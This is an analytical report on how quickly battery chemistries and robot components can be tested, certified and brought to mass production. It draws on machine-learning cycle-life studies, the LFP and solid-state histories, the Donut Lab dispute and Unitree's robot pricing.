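Voltage measurements can reveal damage before a battery loses any capacity. Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019) repeatedly fast-charged 124 lithium iron phosphate cells of one commercial type for *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*. The cells lasted from 150 to 2,300 cycles. After 100 cycles, 81 percent of them held slightly more charge than at the start, so capacity was almost no help in predicting which would wear out early. The team instead compared how each cell's voltage fell during its 10th and 100th discharges. Cells whose voltage curves changed more unevenly between the two tended to wear out sooner.

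The full model also used measurements such as temperature and internal resistance. On 40 cells that the team tested only after building the model, its average error was 10.7 percent. Guessing the average life of the training cells gave an error of about 36 percent.

In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (2020), Attia, Grover and colleagues then used early prediction to search for better ways to charge the same type of cell in ten minutes. They had 224 charging patterns to compare and 48 test channels. Testing each pattern three times until the cells wore out would have taken about 560 days. The search took four rounds of four days each because they made predictions after 100 cycles and used a Bayesian optimiser to choose the next patterns.

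This is a 35-fold saving. Early prediction cut each test to a tenth of its length, and the optimiser cut the number of rounds from 14 to 4. But the prediction model was trained on data from 41 cells that the researchers had already cycled to failure, which takes about 40 days. A team starting without such data would need about 56 days in all, a tenfold saving. When Attia and colleagues cycled cells to failure with nine of the patterns, the predicted ranking was largely correct. The predicted lifetimes were somewhat biased, probably because the cells had spent different times in storage.

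The next step was to predict the life of cells that differed from the training data. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the University of Michigan and the battery maker Farasis. One program selects which cells to build and cycle 50 times. Another fits a physics-based model to their voltage curves to estimate quantities such as how quickly lithium moves through the electrodes. A third, which has learned from public data how such quantities relate to cycle life, predicts how long the new cells will last.

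The system was trained on data from small cylindrical cells and tested on 123 large pouch cells of eight types, some with silicon in the anode or very high nickel content. It needed early data from only 63 of the 123 cells, and its average error was 7.2 percent. The result is strong, but Farasis paid for the study and supplied the cells. The team also defined the end of life as 90 percent of capacity, earlier than the usual 80 percent, and many of the cells were fading faster as they aged.

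University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026) reports the team's claim that its system can predict how long unbuilt prototypes will last. In the experiment, those predictions used only temperature and charging and discharging speeds, so they could extend results for a known cell to new operating conditions but could not show how a new electrolyte would change the cell's life.

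The team also estimates that the system cuts testing from 1,333 days to 33, or 2 percent of the usual time. This assumes the laboratory can test only eight cells at once. At two hours per cycle, a full test of 1,000 cycles takes 83 days, and 50 cycles take about 4. With enough channels for every cell, full testing would take 83 days and the new method about 8, because it runs two batches in sequence and uses results from the first to select the second. The method would still be ten times as fast, but it would save two and a half months instead of three and a half years.

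| Work | Cells | Early data needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severson and colleagues | 124 of one type | 100 cycles | 10.7% error on cells tested later |
| Attia and colleagues | 185 of the same type | 100 cycles, about 4 days | Ranking largely correct |
| Zhang and colleagues | 123 large pouch cells of eight types | 50 cycles, about 4 days | 7.2% error |
| *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* | 977 from 16 public data sets | 1 to 100 cycles | About 14–15% error on familiar kinds of lithium-ion cell |

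The broadest test so far is *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025; revised journal version September 2026). Its model learned from 13 lithium-ion datasets and predicted the lives of unseen cells from those datasets with an average error of 15.1 percent. Errors were high when the team applied it directly to sodium-ion cells, zinc-ion cells and large industrial lithium-ion cells. After further training on some cells of each new kind that had completed full life tests, the model beat the best alternative by 19 to 42 percent.

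A different model does better without retraining, at least in its own tests. *Universal Battery Degradation Forecasting Driven by Foundation Model* (2026) reports competitive forecasts of capacity loss on data sets its model had not seen. Zhang and colleagues also succeeded without retraining, possibly because physical quantities carry over between cells better than raw voltage curves do. But their cells were all lithium-ion. Developers of lithium-sulfur or solid-state batteries should still expect to run some full life tests before trusting a prediction.

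Early prediction is most useful for choosing between candidates. Suppose a team improves an additive over three rounds, each with an 83-day life test. The tests take 250 days. If the team instead predicts cell life after 50 cycles in the first two rounds and runs a full test only in the last, testing takes 92 days. The final test is hard to avoid because a buyer cares about the worst cells as well as the average, and a small average prediction error does not show how often cells will fail early.

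### Gears, bearings and artificial muscles

Mechanical parts are often quicker to test than batteries. A robot that bends each knee once a second for eight hours a day bends it about 10 million times in a year. A machine that applies the load ten times a second can match that number in 12 days. Metal fatigue depends mainly on the number and size of the loads, so a steel or aluminium bracket can be put through years of use in a few weeks. Plastic parts usually need slower tests, because rapid bending heats them from the inside and softens them.

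Bearings can also wear out faster under heavier loads. The standard formula for a ball bearing is

L10 = (C/P)³ million revolutions

where L10 is the life that 90 percent of bearings will exceed, P is the load, and C is the load at which L10 is a million revolutions. Doubling the load cuts the life to an eighth. Makers use a similar cube rule for strain wave gears, whose life often depends on the bearing inside the flexible cup. A typical catalogue life is 7,000 to 10,000 hours at the rated torque, or 10 to 14 months of continuous running. Raising the torque by half shortens this to three or four months.

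A much higher torque could make the teeth skip or the thin cup buckle, which might never happen in normal use. Running the gear faster can hide wear, because speed helps build up a film of oil between the surfaces. A robot's joints often swing slowly back and forth through small angles, which can push the grease out of the contact, so a realistic test has to include those movements. Grease also ages when the joint is still. Its life roughly halves with each 10 to 15 °C of extra heat, so engineers can speed up its ageing by heating it, but only until the heat starts to break it down in new ways.

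Engineers can sometimes predict wear from a short test by measuring how quickly play builds up in a gear, but fatigue cracks give less warning. Machine-learning models can detect cracks from vibration, which helps operators replace parts in time, but the models are less useful for predicting the life of a new design. The widely used PRONOSTIA data set comes from 17 bearings that French researchers overloaded to make them fail within hours. A model trained on such data may not recognise slow wear in a robot's ankle.

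Test times vary more for artificial muscles. At one contraction per second, 10 million contractions take 116 days. A dielectric elastomer that can run at 50 cycles per second could finish in just over two days, but a shape-memory wire that cools slowly can't contract much faster than once per second. Raising the voltage to shorten an elastomer test may cause a spark through the film before the electrodes wear. Humidity and the slow hardening of rubber make a calendar test necessary as well as a cycle test. A model for predicting muscle life would have far fewer completed tests to learn from than the battery models do.

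### Approvals for a battery or joint

The tests a part must pass before it can be sold depend on where the robot will work. The durations below are rough estimates for a product that passes the first time, and some steps can overlap.

| Approval | What it covers | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | UN 38.3 tests of batteries for low pressure, heat and cold, vibration, shock, short circuits, crushing and overcharging | 1–2 months |
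| Cell and pack safety | Standards such as IEC 62133-2 for portable batteries or IEC 62619 for industrial ones | 2–4 months |
| Robot safety | Standards such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots or ISO 13482 for personal-care robots | 3–9 months |
| Customer samples | The buyer's own tests of performance and life, often on several versions | 6–24 months |
| Military standards, where they apply | Heat, dust, shock, radio interference, storage life and battery safety | 6–24 months |

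Some of these durations have a physical minimum. For example, the transport rules require ten temperature cycles, each with at least six hours at 72 °C and six at −40 °C, so the test takes at least five days. Much of the remaining time goes to preparing samples, waiting for a place in a laboratory and writing reports. AI could help write the reports and find likely failures before the official test.

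A joint does not need the transport tests, but engineers have to show that its brake, sensors and torque limits work as part of the whole robot. This is difficult for legged robots because an industrial arm can usually stop safely when someone cuts its power, but a humanoid may fall on the person next to it.

A design change can require a new approval. For example, a new cathode or electrolyte can make a battery a new type under the transport rules, so a company that uses AI to improve its battery chemistry every month would probably save up several changes and test them together.

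### Which tests a buyer can skip

A government can let people use a battery before anyone knows how it will age, but it cannot fit ten years of ageing into a month. It can also waive certificates, accept a laboratory's early results or move its own applications to the front of the queue. The transport rules already exempt production runs of up to 100 batteries and prototypes being shipped for testing, provided the sender packs them more carefully.

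A buyer can also shorten testing by requiring a shorter life. An army that plans to replace its robots' batteries every two years does not need proof that they last ten. With an acceleration factor of 3.4, a two-year calendar-life test takes seven months. For a factory that can easily swap packs, a cheap battery that lasts one year may be good enough.

A maker can also start selling while the life test is still running. At 2.5 hours per cycle, a test that starts on the day of the first sale reaches 1,000 cycles after 104 days. By then, a customer's robot that charges three times a day has done only 312. If the test batteries start to fade early, the maker has months to replace the ones in customers' robots. This works well for gradual wear but gives much less protection against a rare defect that starts a fire.

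Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 shows how hard such defects are to find. Samsung released the phone in August 2016 and recalled it two weeks later because some batteries had caught fire. It put the rate at 24 phones per million. At that rate, a test of 229 phones would have had about a 0.5 percent chance of including a faulty one, and a 90 percent chance would have required about 96,000 phones. Samsung quickly sent out replacements with batteries from another supplier, but some of those caught fire too, because of a different manufacturing defect. Samsung stopped selling the phone in October.

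The phone had passed the usual certification, so more of the same tests would probably not have helped. X-raying cells, taking samples apart and checking every cell as it leaves the line are better ways to find such defects. For a buyer in a hurry, shortening the life test could therefore be less risky than skipping these inspections. A defect could also do more harm in a humanoid, whose battery stores more than a hundred times as much energy as a phone's.

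Regulators can also approve a product based on a wrong estimate. Boeing calculated that the battery in its 787 airliner would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries failed within two weeks in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Regulators then grounded the aircraft for about three months.

Governments sometimes accept such risks. In 2007, the US military ordered thousands of mine-resistant trucks before it had finished testing them, because roadside bombs were killing soldiers in lighter vehicles. Many of the trucks needed repairs or upgrades after delivery. A government that urgently wanted robots for a war could make the same choice, and could limit the danger by storing and charging the robots away from people. This would be harder with household robots, which charge in the homes where people sleep.

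## From a new battery chemistry to mass production

A battery chemistry can pass its life tests and still be years from mass production, because a factory has to make thousands of good cells every day at a price buyers will pay.

### How long earlier chemistries took

Lithium cobalt oxide, lithium iron phosphate (LFP) and nickel manganese cobalt oxide (NMC) are cathode materials for lithium-ion cells. Sodium-ion cells work much like lithium-ion cells but move sodium ions instead of lithium ions.

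| Chemistry | First laboratory result | Working cell | First sale | Large market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium cobalt oxide | 1980 | 1986 | 1991 | Late 1990s, in portable electronics |
| LFP | 1997 | About 2000 | Early 2000s | Early 2010s in Chinese electric vehicles, 2025 worldwide |
| NMC | About 2000 | 2001 | About 2008 | By 2019 in Chinese electric vehicles |
| Sodium-ion | About 1980 | Late 1980s | Early 2020s | Not yet |
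| Solid-state with lithium metal | Late 1970s | 1980s | 2011, in cars with heated polymer cells | Not yet |

The dates for the cobalt oxide prototype and first sale come from the IEA's *The rise of lithium-ion batteries* (2026), and those for the first sales of LFP and NMC come from McKinsey's *The battery chemistries powering the future of electric vehicles*. Many of the other dates are approximate.

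Reid (2025), an analyst at the commodities firm CRU, writes that LFP and NMC took roughly ten years to go from the laboratory to the mass market. That is about right if the mass market starts with the first large sales. But LFP had 13 percent of the battery market in 2019 and reached 52 percent in 2025, 28 years after the first laboratory result.

How long a new chemistry seems to take depends just as much on the start date chosen. Lithium cobalt oxide took 11 years from the physicist John Goodenough's first experiments to Sony's first sale. But Sony started work on the battery only in 1985, according to Eisler (2016), in *Cold War computers, California supercars, and the pursuit of lithium-ion power*, so a company with a product in mind needed about six years. Solid-state batteries look slowest of all, at nearly 60 years, if the count starts with the battery Ford built in the 1960s. That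 battery had a solid ceramic electrolyte, but its electrodes were molten and it ran at 350 °C, so it has little in common with the cells that companies are developing now.

### Lithium iron phosphate

In the first experiments with LFP, only about 60 percent of the lithium came out of the crystal, even at a low current. Lithium moves through the crystal along parallel tunnels that do not connect, so a misplaced iron atom can block a tunnel. The crystal also barely conducts electrons.

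Chemists fixed this in two ways. They made the particles smaller. The time an ion needs to cross a particle grows with the square of the distance, so a particle a tenth as wide fills about 100 times as fast. They also heated the powder with a carbon compound such as sugar, which coated each particle with a thin, conductive layer of carbon. Researchers in Montreal had described the coating by about 1999. Conductivity is quick to measure and battery makers already mixed carbon into their electrodes, so an automated laboratory might have found the coating in months, but that could have saved at most two of the 28 years.

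Making the powder consistently took longer. If air leaks into the furnace, some of the iron oxidises and the powder stores less lithium. Very fine powder also absorbs water and packs loosely on the foil. A stray speck of iron can dissolve and later cause a short circuit. Engineers had to find and fix these problems on production equipment, and they are still improving the process. According to Reid, the powder can now be packed more tightly, which has made fast-charging LFP cells possible.

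Patents slowed the adoption of lithium iron phosphate batteries outside China. The University of Texas and the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec fought companies in court over the patents for about a decade. An agreement let Chinese manufacturers use the technology without paying royalties as long as they sold the cells in China. The main patents expired in 2022. More generous licensing, but not better chemistry, could have removed this delay.

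The Chinese government then created most of the demand. According to the IEA, the government used electric buses at the 2008 Olympics, began a programme to electrify public fleets in 2009, and subsidised private buyers from 2013. Annual sales of electric vehicles rose from under 20,000 in 2013 to over 300,000 in 2016. From 2015 to 2019, only cars with batteries from approved suppliers qualified for subsidies, and all those suppliers were Chinese.

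The Chinese government also set LFP back. According to McKinsey, about 90 percent of Chinese electric vehicles used LFP until 2015, when the government began to pay larger subsidies for cars with a longer range. Carmakers switched to NMC, which stores more energy per kilogram, and by 2019 NMC had about 90 percent of the market. LFP recovered after 2020, when nickel and cobalt became expensive and China was phasing out the subsidies.

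Better packs helped too. LFP is less likely to catch fire than NMC, so the carmaker BYD could make long, thin "blade" cells and build them into the structure of the pack, without separate housings for groups of cells. The average pack in the best-selling LFP cars stored about 80 Wh/kg in 2014 and 140 in 2023. Blade cells needed no new cathode material, so better thinking might have shortened this delay by several years.

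LFP also shows that the chemistry that stores the most energy is not always the best choice. Reid gives LFP cells in cars a life of over 6,000 cycles, compared with 2,500 for NMC. For a robot that charges three times a day, that is about five and a half years with LFP and a little over two with NMC.

### Yield and pilot lines

A cell is good only if every step in making it succeeds. If a process has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the yield is pⁿ.

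| Success rate of each of 20 steps | Cells that pass all 20 | Cells started per 100 good ones |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 279 |
| 99% | 82% | 122 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 102 |

A laboratory that makes 20 cells by hand can throw away four and still publish a good result. A factory that discards the same share needs 25 percent more materials and machine time per good cell than it would if every cell worked, unless it catches the faults early.

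Large cells are even harder to make. If a cell contains 24 ceramic sheets and each sheet has a 99 percent chance of being free of serious flaws, 79 percent of cells will have no flawed sheet. If the sheets are four times as large and flaws are equally common per square centimetre, that figure falls to 38 percent. A manufacturer can avoid most of this loss by inspecting sheets before stacking them, but only if the inspection detects the serious flaws.

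Engineers use a pilot line to find these faults. To tell with reasonable confidence whether a new machine setting has cut failures at one step from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, they have to make about 4,700 cells with the old setting and another 4,700 with the new one. That takes nine or ten days on a line that makes 1,000 cells a day, but 15 months in a laboratory that makes 20 a day. Building a pilot line earlier can therefore save more time than analysing the laboratory's data more cleverly.

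AI can help if it detects defects early, for example by finding cracks in images of the ceramic, so that manufacturers don't have to wait to count failed cells. This requires sensors and examples of failure, and established manufacturers have plenty of both. The Chinese battery maker CATL typically has more than 3,000 sensors on a production line, according to Scientific American. Halle Cheeseman, the former ARPA-E programme director, doubts that American manufacturers would know where to put 300 sensors.

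### QuantumScape and Factorial

QuantumScape has spent 15 years and run up losses of more than $3.9 billion developing a cell with a ceramic electrolyte. The cell is built without an anode. During the first charge, lithium from the cathode forms a metal layer that serves as the anode, which saves the cost of a lithium foil.

The main scientific problem is the boundary between the lithium and the ceramic. When the cell discharges, lithium leaves the surface unevenly, and small gaps appear. The current then concentrates where the layers still touch, lithium builds up there, and the soft metal can push through the hard ceramic. Pressing the layers together closes the gaps, but too much pressure cracks the ceramic. QuantumScape used density functional theory, the method behind the big crystal searches, to find a ceramic compatible with lithium, so computation was already helping well before the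 recent AI models.

The company then had to make large amounts of the ceramic, all of it thin, flat and nearly free of defects. Its Cobra process cut the heat treatment from hours to minutes. If six hours become six minutes, a furnace of the same size can treat 60 times as much. Tim Holme, QuantumScape's chief technology officer, told Scientific American that the company "got lucky", because nothing guaranteed that the material would keep its properties when heated so fast. More furnaces and experiments might have revealed sooner that it would, but they could not have produced a fast process if the material did not allow one.

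QuantumScape opened an automated pilot line, the Eagle Line, in February 2026. In its announcement, QuantumScape (2026) warned that results from sample cells "may not be replicated at scale". On its second-quarter earnings call, QuantumScape (2026) reported that the line's core machines were available more than 90 percent of the time, and that it aimed to double output in the second half of the year. Availability does not measure yield, and 90 percent is not very high for a chain of machines. If ten machines in a row, with no stock of parts between them, were each available 90 percent of the time and stopped independently, all ten would be running at once only 35 percent of the time.

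The next step is a line that can make 100 megawatt-hours of cells a year, with production planned to start in 2028, as Prior (2026) reports in *QuantumScape (NYSE: QS) Narrows Q3 Loss*. At about 20 watt-hours per cell, that is about 14,000 cells a day. Moving up to a car-battery factory means going from 1,000 cells a day to 100,000 or more, according to Scientific American, and at least 14 Western battery start-ups have failed since January 2025 while attempting that increase.

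Robots need far fewer cells than cars. The planned line could fill 50,000 packs of 2 kWh a year, about three times the number of humanoids made in 2025. QuantumScape intends the cells for data centres, aircraft and defence, but at that output robot makers may not have to wait for a full-size factory. Cheeseman estimates that early solid-state cells cost two to three times as much as ordinary ones, but robot makers can pay more because even a few hundred extra dollars would add little to a robot with $30,000 of parts.

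Factorial chose a polymer electrolyte, which is easier to manufacture but makes the chemistry harder, because polymers generally conduct ions less well than the best ceramics. The electrolyte sits next to a very thin layer of lithium metal. The company designed the cell so that manufacturers can use about 80 percent of their existing equipment. The carmaker Stellantis began road tests of Factorial's cells in a Dodge Charger in June 2026.

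Neither company has reached mass production. Toyota says it will have solid-state cells in cars within two years, and Cheeseman guesses they will reach mainstream electric cars in the early 2030s. Jeff Sakamoto, a materials scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is more doubtful and sees a wide gap between public expectations and the state of the technology.

### What would have removed each delay

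These judgements benefit from hindsight, which makes the right experiment look more obvious than it was.

| Delay | When | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| No safe anode for lithium cobalt oxide | 1980 to about 1985 | Better thinking and more experiments |
| The usual solvent destroyed graphite anodes | 1970s to about 1990 | More experiments |
| LFP conducted poorly | 1997 to about 1999 | Better thinking and more experiments |
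| LFP patents outside China | About 2001 to 2022 | Money or a licensing agreement |
| Few buyers for LFP | 2000s | Money, through subsidies or public orders |
| LFP packs stored too little energy | Until about 2020 | Better thinking about pack design |
| Slow heat treatment of QuantumScape's ceramic | Until the mid-2020s | More experiments and some luck |
| Low yield on a new type of line | Still under way | Money for equipment, then experiments on it |
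| Ageing tests and trials in customers' products | Every new chemistry | Mostly time |

The slow development of the graphite anode is the best example of a delay that an automated laboratory could have shortened. Early researchers usually dissolved their lithium salts in propylene carbonate, which enters graphite and splits its layers apart. Ethylene carbonate, a very similar molecule, forms a protective film instead. It is solid at room temperature, so it was unattractive until researchers diluted it with a thinner liquid. Sony at first avoided the problem by using less orderly forms of carbon. Its first-generation cells stored 80 Wh/kg, and its third generation, which used graphite, stored 155. A robot that tried every common solvent and mixture would probably have found the ethylene carbonate mixture within weeks.

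### Drop-in changes

Some improvements reach customers much faster because existing factories can make them. In the standard example, a manufacturer adds a few percent of silicon or silicon oxide to the graphite in the anode and coats the foil with the same machines. By the earlier formula for specific energy, an anode with 5 percent silicon holds about 46 percent more charge per gram than one with only graphite, but the whole cell stores only about 7 percent more energy per kilogram. When Tesla put some silicon in its anodes in 2015, the capacity of its largest pack rose 6 percent, from 85 to 90 kWh.

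Phone makers have since gone further. The Chinese company Honor sold a phone with a silicon-carbon anode in 2023, and several large competitors followed within two years. AI could speed up this kind of change considerably, because the factory, the buyers and most of the test methods already exist. But each step is small, and silicon swells, which limits how much of it a manufacturer can add without redesigning the cell.

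Sodium-ion cells spent about 40 years in laboratories before moving quickly into cars. CATL announced its first sodium-ion cell in 2021, as lithium prices were rising, and by early 2024 a Chinese carmaker was delivering cars with cells from another supplier. Manufacturers can make sodium-ion cells on much the same equipment as lithium-ion cells. But lithium became cheap again, which weakened the reason to switch. Reid expects factories and supply chains to mature only around 2030.

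Even a chemistry that suits existing equipment can take decades to reach mass production. General Motors and LG Energy Solution plan to sell cells with lithium- and manganese-rich cathodes from 2028, nearly 30 years after researchers first described them. These cathodes hold more charge than NMC and suit current production methods, but they wear out too soon. Reid estimates that they need to last about 2,000 cycles to match NMC on lifetime cost. Switching between two mature chemistries can also be expensive. McKinsey notes that a line built for NMC cells can make LFP cells, but that doing so is often uneconomical, and that producers of cathode powder need a different line for each chemistry.

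### Whether demand and money will shorten future delays

Optimists can argue that future delays will be shorter than these histories suggest, because earlier inventors had no customers and little money. Eisler's account supports this. Battery makers turned down Goodenough's cathode because it was too expensive for cars and they had no safe anode to go with it. Oil prices fell in the 1980s, and interest in electric cars fell with them. Goodenough was short of money and gave up the patent rights, so he received none of the royalties, which later ran into billions of dollars.

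Today, a chemist with a good cathode would have no trouble finding someone to test it. The IEA values the lithium-ion market at more than $150 billion a year and calculates that annual demand has grown almost 1,000-fold since 2000. It suggests that creating a large, predictable market may have been the most important thing the Chinese government did for its battery industry.

Solid-state batteries are the main evidence against the argument. QuantumScape has had billions of dollars and Volkswagen's backing, yet it has spent longer on its cell than Sony did on the first lithium-ion battery. Exxon also had money, and the 1973 oil crisis gave it a reason to hurry. It began selling a lithium-metal battery in 1977, about a year after its chemist Stanley Whittingham published the idea, but needles of lithium caused short circuits and fires. Three other rechargeable lithium-metal batteries later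 reached the market and also failed, two of them for safety reasons.

Large markets also make it harder for new chemistries to enter. Reid estimates that leading Chinese manufacturers made LFP cells for about $44 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, roughly half what it cost two years earlier. A new chemistry has to compete with that cost from the start of production, when its yield is lowest. Reid expects entirely new chemistries to affect the market only around 2040, though this forecast does not appear to account for AI speeding up research.

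The optimists are probably right about drop-in changes, where earlier delays came largely from a lack of buyers. For a cell that needs a new manufacturing process, more funding allows more pilot lines and more attempts at once, but engineers still have to learn from each round before planning the next.

### What evidence a battery claim needs

The disputed solid-state cell from Donut Lab, a Finnish start-up, shows why a buyer should ask exactly what a laboratory tested. In January 2026, the company announced a cell that it said stored 400 Wh/kg, lasted up to 100,000 cycles and was ready for production. The cell was due in customers' motorcycles by the end of March. Donut Lab raised $25 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to *Startup’s ‘miracle’ solid-state battery actually uses lithium-ion chemistry* (Tyson, 2026).

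The Finnish research centre VTT tested several cells for the company. Its measurements appear sound, but it did not check the chemistry. *Donut Lab Solid-State Battery V1 High Temperature Performance Test* (Hentunen, 2026) describes the cell only as one that the customer "identified as a solid-state battery cell". In June, more than 20 outside experts used VTT's data to identify it as lithium-ion. A battery's voltage falls as it discharges, in a pattern that depends on its electrodes, and this cell's pattern matched a high-nickel cathode with a graphite anode. The experts also put its specific energy below 300 Wh/kg.

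On 1 September, VTT did measure 409 Wh/kg, but in a different cell, designed to store more energy (Hentunen, 2026, *Donut Battery V1.5 Energy Density Test*). Donut Lab supplied only one of these cells, and VTT discharged it twice, over about ten hours each time, whereas most humanoids drain their packs in two to four hours. Electrek's *Donut Lab hits 409 Wh/kg in battery lab test* (2026) points out that Amprius already sells a liquid-electrolyte lithium-ion cell rated at 450 Wh/kg. The result therefore shows that Donut Lab's cell has a high energy density, but not that it is solid-state.

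Donut Lab next tried to prove that its battery contained almost no lithium. The testing company Intertek found 3.4 parts per million of lithium in a sample, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Donut Lab really wants us to believe its 'miracle solid-state battery' is real*. An ordinary high-nickel cathode is about 7 percent lithium by weight, some 20,000 times as much, so the sample can't have contained one. But Donut Lab had taken the cell apart itself, and Intertek tested only for lithium and sodium. Unless the experts misread the voltage curves, the sample came from a different kind of cell than the one VTT had tested in the spring.

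| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Wh/kg | Tests of several cells from one batch at a normal discharge rate | One cell, discharged very slowly |
| No lithium | An outside laboratory opens a tested cell and measures all the main elements | Two elements, in pieces that the company supplied |
| Solid electrolyte | The same laboratory looks for liquid inside | Layers connected in series, in another cell |
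| 100,000 cycles | Long tests of many cells | No long test |
| Ready for production | Yield, daily output and cells taken from products on sale | No production vehicle on the road by September |

The claim about cycle life could not have come from a complete test of a recent cell. Even with five-minute charges and five-minute discharges, 100,000 cycles would take almost two years. A company can reasonably extrapolate from a shorter test, but it then has to publish the test and the method.

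More tests of hand-picked cells would not settle the matter. In October, Sandle (2026) reported in *Donut Battery cold-weather test points to resilient performance at -30°C* that a cell had kept 97 percent of its capacity in the cold, which would be useful for an outdoor robot whatever the chemistry. A robot maker would learn more by asking for 229 cells from a single production batch and choosing some at random for an outside laboratory to open. That is enough cells for the reliability test described earlier, and a pilot line that makes 1,000 good cells a day could supply them in about six hours.

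## What makes robots cheaper: larger production or new materials

Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, but volume is not always the main cause. The cause matters because if volume alone lowered costs, a government could get cheap robots by ordering millions of them, and a faster search for materials would hardly affect the price. For lithium-ion cells, chemistry research lowered costs more than larger factories did. Robots, however, have become cheaper mainly through smaller bodies, simpler gears, Chinese suppliers and lower markups, and no newly discovered material seems to have played a part.

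### The experience curve

An experience curve relates a product's unit cost to its cumulative output, the total number made so far:

cost = first cost × (cumulative output)^−b

Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^−b. If b is 0.32, that factor is 0.8, so each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in cumulative output, multiply the cost by 0.8^10, or 0.11, a fall of 89 percent.

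A good fit to this curve does not show that volume caused the fall in cost. Suppose that research makes batteries 10.6 percent cheaper every year, however many are produced, and that cumulative output doubles every two years. The cost then falls by 20 percent with each doubling, which fits an experience curve perfectly even though volume contributed nothing. Lower costs can also raise output, because cheaper products attract more buyers.

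Whether volume or research lowers the cost matters when production expands quickly. If volume does, ten doublings of production in three years would cut the cost by the full 89 percent, whereas research that lowers it by 10.6 percent a year would cut it by only 29 percent in that time.

The rate can also change. According to the IEA, the price of battery cells fell by around 80 percent from 2000 to 2010, while annual demand rose a little over tenfold. The price therefore fell roughly 38 percent with each doubling of annual demand. By 2025, prices were 97 percent below their 2000 level and demand was almost 1,000 times as high, so the rate after 2010 was only about 25 percent. Extending the first decade's trend would have predicted a 2025 price less than a third of the actual one.

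### Why lithium-ion cells became cheaper

*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) compares a common size of cylindrical cell from 1995–2000 with the same size from 2010–2015 to find out why the cost fell from about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour, adjusted for inflation. For each material, the paper multiplies the amount in a cell by the material's price and divides by the yield. It then adds the costs that depend on the size of the factory, such as labour and equipment.

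Many of these numbers changed at once, so the team needed a rule for dividing the credit among them. For example, if a material's price halves and a cell needs only a quarter as much of it, the cost of that material per cell falls to an eighth. That is three halvings, one from the price and two from the amount, so a third of the credit goes to the price and two-thirds to the amount.

| Change between the late 1990s and early 2010s | Share of the fall in cost |
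|---|---|
| More charge in a cell of the same size | 38% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Other materials and hardware cheaper | 21% |
| Lower costs for labour, equipment and energy | 14% |
| Cells use more of the cathode's capacity | 9.5% |
| Higher yields | 2% |
| Larger foil area, which raised costs | −2.5% |

The team then assigned each change to a broader cause. Research and development accounts for 54 percent of the fall, larger scale for 30 percent, and learning from routine production for 2 percent. The other 14 percent has mixed causes, such as changes in metal prices. More than 90 percent of the research share came from chemistry and materials science. These fields therefore account for about half of the fall, more than scale does. Research and development remained the largest cause under nearly all the alternative assignments the team tried.

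How much credit research gets depends partly on definitions. Ziegler and colleagues count pilot lines as research. They also credit research with a third of the fall in cathode material prices, because the data could not show the true split. Sales probably paid for some of the research too, since much of the investment came after lithium-ion batteries were on the market, according to MIT News.

Chemistry research also covers more than new materials. The charge that a cell's cathode could hold rose from 1.7 to 3.1 amp-hours, because the cathode material stored about 30 percent more charge per gram and manufacturers fitted about 40 percent more of it into each cell. By the same rule for sharing credit, more than half of the gain came from fitting in more material. Manufacturers did this with thinner foils and separators and thicker electrodes, which a search for new cathode crystals would not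 have found.

The comparison also stops in 2015. In solar panels, research was the main reason costs fell until about 2001, after which scale became more important. The same shift may well have happened in batteries since 2015, as Chinese factories grew.

### Robot prices since 2018

Unitree, a Chinese company, is one of the two largest makers of humanoids and also sells four-legged robots. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) lists the prices of its four-legged robots by year. Zhang (2025) gives launch prices for several Chinese humanoids, and Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* and Humanoid.guide's *China humanoid prices plunge as Unitree cites 72% drop* give prices from 2026. Outside China, the robotics company 1X offers its Neo humanoid for $20,000 (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot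 will do your household chores for you*).

| Robot | Date | Price | Above production cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Laikago, quadruped | 2018 | $45,000 | Unknown |
| Unitree A1, quadruped | 2020 | $15,000 | Unknown |
| Unitree Go1, quadruped | 2021 | from $2,700 | Unknown |
| Unitree Go2, quadruped | 2026 | from $1,600 | Probably |
| Unitree H1, humanoid | 2023 | about $83,000 on average | Yes |
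| Unitree G1, humanoid | 2024 | from about $14,000 | Probably |
| Unitree G1, humanoid | March 2026 | from about $12,000 | Probably |
| Unitree R1, humanoid | July 2025 | from about $5,600 | Unknown |
| Unitree R1, humanoid | June 2026 | about $4,100 | Unknown |
| Booster K1, humanoid | October 2025 | about $4,200 | Unknown |
| 1X Neo, humanoid | February 2026 | $20,000 | Unknown |
| Noetix Bumi, humanoid | June 2026 | about $1,270 | Unknown, and partly subsidised |

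Government subsidies and a discount from the shopping site lower Bumi's price, so it is a poor guide to what the robot costs to make. Starting prices can also exaggerate a trend. The cheapest Unitree quadruped now costs 96 percent less than the Laikago did, but the laboratory version of the Go1 cost up to $8,500, only 81 percent less than the Laikago. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the G1's price at $27,300 before tax, down from more than $50,000 over 12 to 18 months. Their figure is probably higher than $12,000 because it is for versions that researchers can program.

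Lower markups account for nearly all of the recent drop in the price of Unitree's humanoids. The average one sold for 593,400 yuan in 2023 and 166,400 in 2025, a drop of 72 percent. Over the same period, the gross margin on humanoids, the share of the price left after the direct costs of production, fell from 88 to 63 percent, according to 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演*. These figures imply that the cost of making one fell only 16 percent, from about 73,000 yuan to 61,000. The comparison is rough, because Unitree sold just five humanoids in 2023, all of the large H1 model, while most of its later sales were of the smaller G1.

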